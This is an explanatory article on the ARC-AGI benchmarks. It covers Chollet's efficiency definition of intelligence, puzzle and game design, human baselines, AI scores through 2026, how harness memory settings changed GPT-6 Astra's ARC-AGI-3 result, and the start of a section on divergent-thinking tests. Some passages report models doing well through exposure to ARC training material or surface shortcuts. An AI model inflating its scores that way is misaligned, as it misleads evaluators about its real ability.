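IQ tests and composite indices measure what a test-taker can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that this is the wrong thing to measure in machines, because developers can make a system highly skilled at almost any known task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and made a set of grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test for it. A harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. Early AI scores on both were low, and some people took them as evidence that AI was nowhere near human reasoning.

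### Intelligence as efficiency

In Chollet's formula, each task that a system learns makes a contribution to its intelligence. In outline, the contribution is:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The last three terms are relative to the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program that the system in effect contains before learning. Experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share supplied by neither the starting system nor the simplest solution to the training examples. The full measure averages the contributions over many tasks and gives more weight to those that people value more.

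Suppose two systems both learn a task perfectly (skill = 1), and its generalisation difficulty is 0.3 for each. The first system has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so its result is 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1. The second has priors of 0.6 and experience of 0.3, so its result is 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.33. They perform equally well, but by this definition the first is three times as intelligent on this task.

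Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. ARC-AGI is designed to control them. Every puzzle follows its own rule and comes with only a few examples, which limits experience. The puzzles use no language or facts about the world, and assume only what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge: knowing that objects hold together and persist and that agents pursue goals, and understanding small numbers and simple geometry.

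The score is the percentage of puzzles solved, which measures skill. It reflects efficiency only if the test-takers start with similar knowledge and have had little practice. Chollet advised against giving such a test to AI systems with more extensive priors than people have. A language model trained on much of the internet may well have such priors, so even scores on Chollet's own benchmark fit his definition of intelligence poorly.

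### What the puzzles look like

Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with an input and an output in each pair. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the input into the output, then applies it to a new input. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours. An answer counts only if the grid is the right size and every cell is correct. The current rules allow two attempts.

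In one of the 2019 puzzles, the input shows the beginning of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the output, the line continues until it touches the obstacle, then bounces off. Most people see this almost at once. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles usually combine several rules. In one, coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes serve as a key, and the solver has to give each other shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

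People see these grids as pictures, while language models often receive them as rows of digits that stand for colours, so they don't take quite the same test.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

Chollet reported that each puzzle in the original set had been solved by at least one of three people with high IQs. Two people later took the private test puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. Ordinary people do less well. In *H-ARC*, LeGris and Vong (2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public puzzles and found average scores of 76.2% on the training half and 64.2% on the evaluation half.

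*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful study for the second version of the puzzles. The researchers tested 407 members of the public in a conference room, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every puzzle solved. Participants solved 62% of the test grids they attempted. Their scores had no clear relationship to their occupation, mathematical background or experience with puzzles.

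Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and the researchers then kept it only if at least two of them had solved at least part of it within two attempts. So the claim that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is true partly because the researchers removed the puzzles that failed this test. Pooling people's results also raises the figure a lot. If eight people each have an independent 60% chance of solving any given puzzle, about 99% of the puzzles will be solved by at least two of them.

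Pooling AI systems raises their results too. In a 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1, the best entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, but the entries together solved 49%. The fair comparison for a single model is with a single person. ARC Prize (2025), the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, gave the average human score as 60% in its launch announcement for ARC-AGI-2.

The second version also takes people longer. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the third version, reports averages of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Chollet and colleagues' study of ARC-AGI-2 gives an average of 2.7 minutes, but either figure suggests that ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require some thought.

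### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Two kinds of AI system take these tests. Frontier models, the strongest that companies offer, run in data centres with no fixed limit on cost, so their scores show what AI can do at all. Competition entries run without internet access on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, and show what AI can do on a small budget. In 2025 an entry had twelve hours on four modest graphics chips, about $50 worth of computing, to solve 240 puzzles.

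The best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 20% in 2020 to only about 34% in early 2024, although developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in that time. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) concluded that a large gap remained between people and OpenAI's GPT-4 on ConceptARC, a set of similar puzzles grouped by concept.

In late 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. o3 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

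The same version scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4.5, which did not reason at length, scored 0%. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise, so we can't read much into the difference. By December 2025, though, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle. In its review of that year, ARC Prize (2025) also reported 54% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro inside a harness that repeatedly checked and revised its answers, compared with 31% without the harness. The later scores in this table are from ARC Prize's *Results*:

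| Frontier model | Date of result | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | May 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | – | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Competition entries improved later. The 2024 winner scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 using test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters on each puzzle's examples before answering. The 2025 competition switched to ARC-AGI-2, and the winning entry scored 24.03% at about $0.20 per puzzle. By December 2025, frontier models were already scoring well above that.

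A year later, the winner scored 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%, ARC Prize's target for its grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It again ran on four of the modest chips within twelve hours, using an open-source language model that Frieder had to compress heavily to fit.

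### The argument from low scores

In spring 2025, soon after o3's 3% score appeared, a writer on an online forum argued that it was clear evidence that the best AI was far below human general intelligence, because the puzzles were easy for ordinary people and their makers had meant them as a low bar. The writer added that a high score would not show the opposite. Similarly, a model that can't play hangman is far from AGI, but learning to play it wouldn't make it AGI.

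The argument treats a good score as a necessary condition:

1. Anything with human-level general intelligence would do well on ARC-AGI-2.
2. o3 did not do well on it.
3. Therefore o3 lacks human-level general intelligence.

This reasoning is valid, even though it works in only one direction. If every mammal has a heart, an animal without a heart is not a mammal, but an animal with one may be a fish.

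The first premise is too strong, because the average person solves only 60% of the puzzles, and a person who solved 20% would still have general intelligence in the ordinary sense. But the argument also works with a weaker premise, that a system with human-level general intelligence would very probably score above 5%. That is plausible if the harness works properly, which it didn't always do. When ARC Prize ran o3 at its highest setting, the model failed to return answers to most of the puzzles, and ARC Prize left those runs off its leaderboard. The hangman example had a similar problem, since another participant in the discussion got the same model to play correctly.

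A bigger difficulty is the word "far", because failing a necessary condition shows that something is missing, but not how much. The gap between o3 and people varied widely on the same kind of puzzle. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored 53%, about 11 points below the average person in LeGris and Vong's study (64%). On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 3%, 57 points below the human average (60%).

ARC-AGI-2 also consists of puzzles chosen because machines found them hard. Its designers removed puzzles that entries in the 2020 competition had solved, and wrote new ones around weaknesses they had observed in reasoning models. This is a good way to find out what AI still lacks, but machines will score low on tasks chosen because people can do them and machines can't, however close the two are on everything else. People would similarly score near zero on a benchmark of multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads, but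 that wouldn't show that they lack general intelligence.

Other scores from the time make it even harder to read the percentage as a distance from human reasoning. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe a network with only 7 million parameters that scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger scored 13.33% on the public puzzles with a program that contains no neural network and costs a small fraction of a cent per puzzle. If the score measured distance from human reasoning, both systems would have been closer to it than o3, which could also write software and discuss contract law. Chollet (2019) also rules out this reading, because he holds that comparing the highest skill two systems reach does not compare their intelligence, and that their efficiency can't be meaningfully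 compared when their skill levels are very different.

### How much should a low score change someone's mind?

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work this out. The numbers here are invented, but they show which assumptions matter.

Suppose someone in early 2025 thought there was a 10% chance that o3 had human-level general reasoning. If it did, a score under 5% would be very surprising, say a 2% chance, to allow for faults in the harness. If it didn't, such a score would be likely, say 90%. After seeing the score, the probability should be:

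(0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.0025

That is 0.25%, a fortyfold drop. Someone who started at 30% would end up at about 1%. The forum writer was right to treat the score as strong evidence about what o3 could do in 2025.

The same score says very little about how long the weakness would last. Suppose the person also thought there was a 50% chance that AI would still be below the human average on these puzzles two years later. A score under 5% is likely if AI is going to be stuck, say 95%. But it is also likely if AI is going to catch up, say 85%, because the makers had picked puzzles that current systems failed. The probability of being stuck becomes:

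(0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.85) ≈ 0.53

The probability that the benchmark will resist AI for years has risen by three percentage points. For it to reach 90%, a low starting score would have to be nine times as likely on a benchmark that resists AI for years as on one that AI soon solves. ARC-AGI-1 gave a reason to doubt this, since the best score on it had more than doubled during 2024. Several people raised this doubt in the forum discussions. One suggested that models might suddenly become good at such puzzles within a generation or two, as they had with other benchmarks.

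The forum writer's claim about high scores is slightly wrong. If a low score counts against human-level reasoning, a score that isn't low must count at least slightly in favour of it. How much it counts depends on how easily a system without such reasoning could do well. Suppose that by 2026, after a year and a half of work on this format, a system without human-level reasoning had a 60% chance of a high score, and a system with it had a 95% chance. A high score would then raise the probability that a system reasons at human level from 10% to about 15%.

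### What the later scores refuted

Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 thirteen months after ARC Prize's researchers listed o3 at 3.0%. This refutes the view that reasoning models would be stuck on such puzzles for years. The forum writer's prediction that the models of 2027 would be only somewhat better than those of 2025 was badly wrong on this benchmark, though the writer had also admitted to having no idea how long the benchmark would stay difficult.

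The later scores came from different models, so they don't show that o3 had the ability, and its 3% remains good evidence about what it could do. The later scores also don't refute the writer's separate forecast that there will be no AGI at the start of 2030, which depends on much more than grid puzzles.

ARC Prize's position also allows for high scores without AGI. It says that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, failing one benchmark of such tasks is enough to show that a system is not AGI, but passing one is not enough to show that it is, because people may still be able to create other tasks that it fails. ARC Prize released another such benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games, in March 2026.

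In 2019 Chollet suggested that a human-level solver of these puzzles could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He compared this hope with earlier expectations about chess programs, which had turned out to be wrong. He called the claim "highly speculative" and acknowledged that nobody had established the test's validity. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the objection that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

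Changes in efficiency, which was the original point of the puzzles, are harder to judge. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost more than a thousandfold. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that high accuracy on this format now required only engineering, but that efficiency still required new scientific ideas. By December, the scores of competition entries had risen from 24.03% to 91.25% on similarly modest hardware.

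That is a large gain in computing efficiency, but Chollet's formula counts priors and experience, which are forms of information. A pretrained language model has an enormous amount of both before its first puzzle. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. This result may be closer to the original idea, though even this model was probably trained on far more puzzles than a person sees before taking the test.

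### High scores without the intended reasoning

The 2020 competition entries that together solved 49% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles mostly used a shortcut, brute-force search, which tries huge numbers of combinations of simple operations until one fits the examples. The organisers also used the same 100 private puzzles for four years and gave out an estimated 10,000 scores on them. Each score gave teams a little information about which changes to their programs helped, so they could adapt the programs to those puzzles without seeing them.

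ARC-AGI-2 was supposed to fix both problems, but reasoning models introduced another. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues describe a form of overfitting that depends on knowledge. Ordinarily, an overfitted model has memorised its training examples and fails on new ones, so a private test set exposes the problem. But a reasoning model can also adapt what it knows to fairly similar problems. If the private puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, a model that has learned from a lot of public material can do well on the private set even if it can't solve really unfamiliar problems.

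Chollet and colleagues' evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours. In its written reasoning, the model still called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC's display uses for those digits. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material. The researchers could not tell whether this material was included deliberately or how much it raised the model's score.

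The colour names undermine the assumption that the test-taker comes to the puzzles with little practice. They don't show that the model had seen any private puzzles, and ARC Prize publishes its training puzzles for people to train on. In his 2019 paper, Chollet wanted a game that nobody could practise for in advance. The winning 2025 entry relied heavily on large numbers of artificial practice puzzles, which that requirement was meant to prevent.

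A more direct approach is to ask solvers what rule they had in mind. If a puzzle's rule is to keep the tallest shape, but the tallest shape in every example also has the most coloured cells, a solver who counts cells will often produce the right grid for the wrong reason. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) looked for such cases on ConceptARC by comparing the rules that people and three reasoning models gave for their answers. When the grids came as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on surface features more often and captured the intended concept less often than people's did. When the grids came as images, accuracy fell sharply, though the models still often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone can therefore overestimate a model's grasp of a concept when the grids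 are text and underestimate it when they are images.

These comparisons assume that the stated rule is the one the solver used, which may not be true of a model or a person. To avoid relying on stated rules alone, *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a solver can apply the rule it inferred to closely related cases. In the imaginary puzzle, a new grid with a tall thin shape next to a short wide one would distinguish the solver who looks at height from the one who counts cells.

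## Why did the same model score 63% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3?

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 come with worked examples of their rules. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small video games whose rules players have to discover by playing. In September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two runs used different harnesses and differed in how much of its earlier thinking the model could draw on when it chose its next move.

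### How the games work

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Players know which actions are available, but nobody tells them what the actions do or what counts as winning. As with the earlier puzzles, models receive the grid as text.

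ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* explains how the games were designed. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Apart from some introductory levels, they rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. To keep the games different, they checked whether one program could play two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike.

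Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, called the semi-private set. Outsiders can't see these games, but they pass through the companies' servers during testing and so might leak. ARC Prize reserves a further 55 fully private games for its competition.

A score on one set of games can't replace a score on another, and it isn't clear which set is harder. The technical paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and treats a gap of up to 15 points between those two sets as normal.

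### How moves become a percentage

The score depends on how many actions an AI needs compared with people. For each level that the AI completes, the technical paper gives this formula:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline, the number of actions a fairly typical successful player took, and a is the number the AI took. Suppose the baseline for a level is 30 actions and the AI takes 40. Its score is (30/40)² = 0.5625, or about 56%. If it takes 60, it scores 25%. ARC Prize stops a model that reaches five times the median human count, here 150 actions, by which point the level would be worth only 4%. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score. (The paper gives the highest possible level score as 115%, but the formula as printed squares 1.15, which makes 132%.)

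Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so an AI that matches the baseline on the first level and then gets stuck scores 1/21, just under 5%. The final result is the average of all the game scores.

The formula makes middling scores hard to interpret. An AI that understood every game could score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline. One that did not understand every game could score about the same by matching the baseline on the levels that carry 63% of the weight and failing the rest.

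### What counts as human level

The human figures come from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize recruited members of the public of various ages, incomes and occupations for 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco, and told them nothing about ARC or AI. It paid them about $130, plus $5 for each game they completed, and gave them one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game. The study reports 458 participants, while the technical paper reports 486, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

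About ten people tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore partly reflects how ARC Prize chose them, as it did for ARC-AGI-2. Individual players completed the public games in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game code-named r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

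ARC Prize has also changed the baseline since the launch in March 2026, when h was the action count of the second-best player on each level. In April, it switched to the median player's count, because a single lucky early choice could decide who came second. It also raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. Suppose five people completed the invented level in 20, 24, 30, 45 and 60 actions. The launch baseline would be 24 and the new one 30, so an AI that took 40 actions would score 36% under the old rule and 56% under the new one. According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised actual scores by only about half a percentage point.

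The April version of the technical paper and ARC Prize's September post with the two scores, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, both define the baseline for a level as the median action count of the players who completed it. The paper adds that when an even number of people complete a level, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts.

Both definitions leave out everyone who failed the level, so a score of 100% means roughly matching a typical successful player. But OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games. Astra's lower score, 62.7%, is about 15 points above that, but it comes from the semi-private games. A difference of that size between the two sets is normal, so it is unclear whether Astra beat the average person in that run.

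### Scores from March to December

In March, the strongest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private games. A model would score about the same if, out of every ten six-level games, it completed the first level of one at the baseline's pace and nothing in the other nine. Much simpler programs could do better on games of this type. A small network that learned which actions changed the picture won a preview contest the summer before, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games.

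Progress was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports 1.5% for Anthropic's next model. By the end of July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. Astra's results came in early September. The table shows scores on the semi-private games under the two harnesses that ARC Prize now uses.

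| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list of results confirms the high scores in the last three rows but doesn't show which harness produced them. The standard-harness scores in those rows come from Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December. The report also attributes the high scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to the Provider Adapter. Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% presumably came from the Provider Adapter too.

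Smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Doing well on the static puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee success on the games, though a better harness might also help smaller models.

Competition entries did much better than the frontier models of the spring. The winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, according to Faisal. The entry that Frieder describes scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard in a nine-hour run on a single graphics card. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which they could still consult after earlier text had dropped out of the model's input.

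### What each harness lets the model remember

A language model has no memory between requests, so before each move the harness gives it a record of the game so far. The model has no other information about the game. The harness also determines whether a reasoning model can reuse its private reasoning from earlier moves.

After GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, OpenAI investigated the cause. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans and ideas behind them. For example, if it pressed a key to test whether a red block was a door, on the next turn it could see that it had pressed the key and that the block had moved. Unless it had written in its reply that the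 block might be a door, it would have to think of that idea again.

The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. One picture has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 pictures fit. The sixth level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so a model could lose the beginning of the level before reaching the end.

The researchers ran the games again with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning available on later turns, and compaction summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

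The 7.8% doesn't belong in this comparison because, as Agentpedia points out, it comes from the semi-private games. The Decoder reported that the 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but those two scores come from different harnesses and probably different sets of games. The 30.2% was about four times the previous record of 7.8%, so it probably comes from the semi-private games too.

In September, ARC Prize ran Astra both ways. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features for managing memory, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts:

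| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
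| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The 63% and 99.9% scores are each the best of six runs under one harness, and they come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranged from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences of a point or two between the adapter scores may well be due to chance.

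Reasoning effort greatly affected Astra's score under the standard harness, where the model had to reconstruct much of its understanding on every turn, but it made almost no difference under the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with no reasoning effort, 34 points higher than in the standard harness with maximum effort. A model set to no effort should have little private reasoning to retain, so this result suggests that a good part of the benefit came from keeping a better record of the game. However, ARC Prize did not test the record and the retained reasoning separately.

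Constantin's title goes too far, though. The adapter manages the model's memory, and an older model gained much less from similar settings. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, more than 60 points below Astra's result on the semi-private ones. That is about four times the gap that ARC Prize treats as normal between the two sets. Under the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and Astra scored 62.7%. The model and the harness both contributed, and both differ in the widely quoted comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%.

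### Which score is the model's real one?

The case for the standard harness is that it treats all providers alike. If each company supplies its own memory software, a difference in scores could come from the software. ARC Prize also can't read the reasoning state that the adapter preserves, so it can't fully check what the model relied on. And ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down.

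The standard harness also still separates the best models, while the adapter scores barely distinguish them. In the last three rows of the table of models, the standard scores range from 49.8% to 81.2%, but the adapter scores are all within three points. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under the standard harness and trails it by about two under the adapter.

In the technical paper, ARC Prize's researchers also objected that results achieved with harnesses reflect the human ingenuity that went into the harness, and that this doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games. They hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried these on the rest of the public set. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game tr87 without a harness, and 97.1% with one from Duke University that let it search its history using Python code. On another game, bp35, it scored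 0% with and without the harness.

This objection is weak against the Provider Adapter, because the adapter worked across 55 hidden games and OpenAI had built the features for general use in its products. The technical paper predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would move into the companies' own systems, as writing out reasoning step by step had a few years earlier.

The argument for the adapter is that people use models with these features turned on. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. Removing that reasoning from every provider's models may handicap some more than others, depending on how their developers trained them. To learn what Astra can do in practice, we need to test it with its normal memory. The Decoder quotes Chollet as accepting "a potential parity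 issue" when providers use different settings, if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize says the games measure four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning. Writing notes to oneself is not on the list. If a model understands a game but loses that understanding because its notes were poor, its low score comes partly from something the games aren't meant to measure, which is one of the two threats to validity that Messick named. ARC Prize could reply that building a model of the game includes deciding what is worth remembering. That is fair up to a point, but people didn't have to rely on notes to remember what they had learned.

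Human players played each game in one continuous session of up to half an hour. They had no scratch pad or code, so even the standard harness gave models a written record that people lacked. But people who press a key to test an idea normally still remember the idea a second later, even if they forget other details. The adapter is closer to these conditions on the point that made the most difference to Astra, which was remembering its reasoning between moves. A human playing under the equivalent of the July harness would forget everything after each key press except the moves and a few jotted notes.

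The 99.9% score therefore seems better for comparing the model with people. The standard score is useful for comparing companies, as long as readers take it as a measure of playing and note-keeping together. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher one and described the benchmark as saturated.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats results from this harness as the performance of the model and its tools together, since people had no such tools.

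Neither of Astra's main scores shows whether it was as new to the games as the human players were. Six months had passed since the launch, and the technical paper warns that developers could train models on large numbers of artificial lookalike games. Comparing harnesses can't show whether OpenAI did this.

### Fewer actions than people, at a higher price

In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. On the invented level with a baseline of 30, that would be about 14 or 15 actions. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation before the launch that people would still play more efficiently than AI even after AI could complete the games. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

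Most of this lead adds nothing to the score, because 26 actions would be enough to reach the cap on that level. The cap also allows a perfect score without matching the baseline on every level, since very efficient play on some levels can make up for a weaker one in the same game.

Counting actions favours models in one respect. ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason at length before each one without lowering its score. For a person, pressing a key is often the quickest way to find out what it does. ARC Prize also paid participants for completing games within a 90-minute session, which gave them a reason to hurry and little reason to save moves. Astra's result shows that it needed less experience of the games than people used, but people trying to save moves might have taken fewer actions too.

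Astra was much less cost-efficient than people. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its participants roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. If people complete the hidden games as often as the public ones, a completed game costs about $35 including the bonus, a tenth of Astra's cost. Participants' pay seems a fairer comparison than the one ARC Prize suggests, which is the electricity a player's brain uses, worth 0.067 cents per game. Astra's cost is a retail price, which covers chips, staff and profit as well as electricity.

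ARC Prize does not call Astra's result AGI, and it said at the launch that a saturated score would not be proof of AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, while most real work is less clearly defined. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and 135 games of one type cover a small part of that.

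Those are good reasons, but ARC Prize gave a different one in the spring. When it released the human data, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." By September, Astra with the adapter had matched or beaten the human baseline on nearly every level, so the dataset no longer supported that claim. The case that AI still falls short of AGI now depends on abilities the games don't test. ARC Prize is designing its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, around one of them, inventing new ideas.

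## Do divergent-thinking tests measure creativity in a language model?

The ability to invent new ideas is hard to test because open-ended questions have no answer key. Psychologists have mostly tested divergent thinking, which means producing many varied and unusual responses to an open prompt. Its counterpart, convergent thinking, means finding the one correct answer, as ARC-AGI's puzzles require. Researchers have given dozens of language models two divergent-thinking tests, one about unrelated words and one about household objects.

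### Ten unrelated words

In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), people name ten words that are as different from each other as possible. The words have to be single English nouns, and names and technical terms don't count.

A program scores the list using word vectors. A word vector is a row of numbers that represents a word, calculated from the contexts in which the word appears in a huge body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "shoes" and "soccer", have vectors that point in similar directions. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, write the score of a list of N words like this:

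score = 100 − 100 × [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ sim(vᵢ, vⱼ)

sim(vᵢ, vⱼ) = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|)

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The sum covers all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of words, so the formula gives 100 minus 100 times the average similarity.

Suppose someone names only three words, and their vectors are cat (4, 3), dog (3, 4) and gravel (−3, 4). All three vectors have a length of 5, so we divide by 25 each time:

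- cat and dog: (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96
- cat and gravel: (4 × −3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0
- dog and gravel: (3 × −3 + 4 × 4) / 25 = 0.28

The average is about 0.413, so the score is 58.7. Most of the lost points come from naming both a cat and a dog. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, so many words can be nearly unrelated to each other. Scores usually fall between 50 and 100. The original rules count only the first seven valid words, so a test-taker can misspell a word or two without penalty.

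### Uses for a brick

The older Alternative Uses Task (AUT) asks for as many unusual uses as possible for an ordinary object. For a brick, building a house is a typical answer and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one. According to *What Enables Novel Thoughts?*, a typical scoring scheme rates the ideas for creativity, novelty and usefulness and also counts them, a measure psychologists call fluency. Rating the ideas takes a lot of work and depends on the raters' taste, so researchers increasingly use a program that measures how far each use is from the object in meaning.

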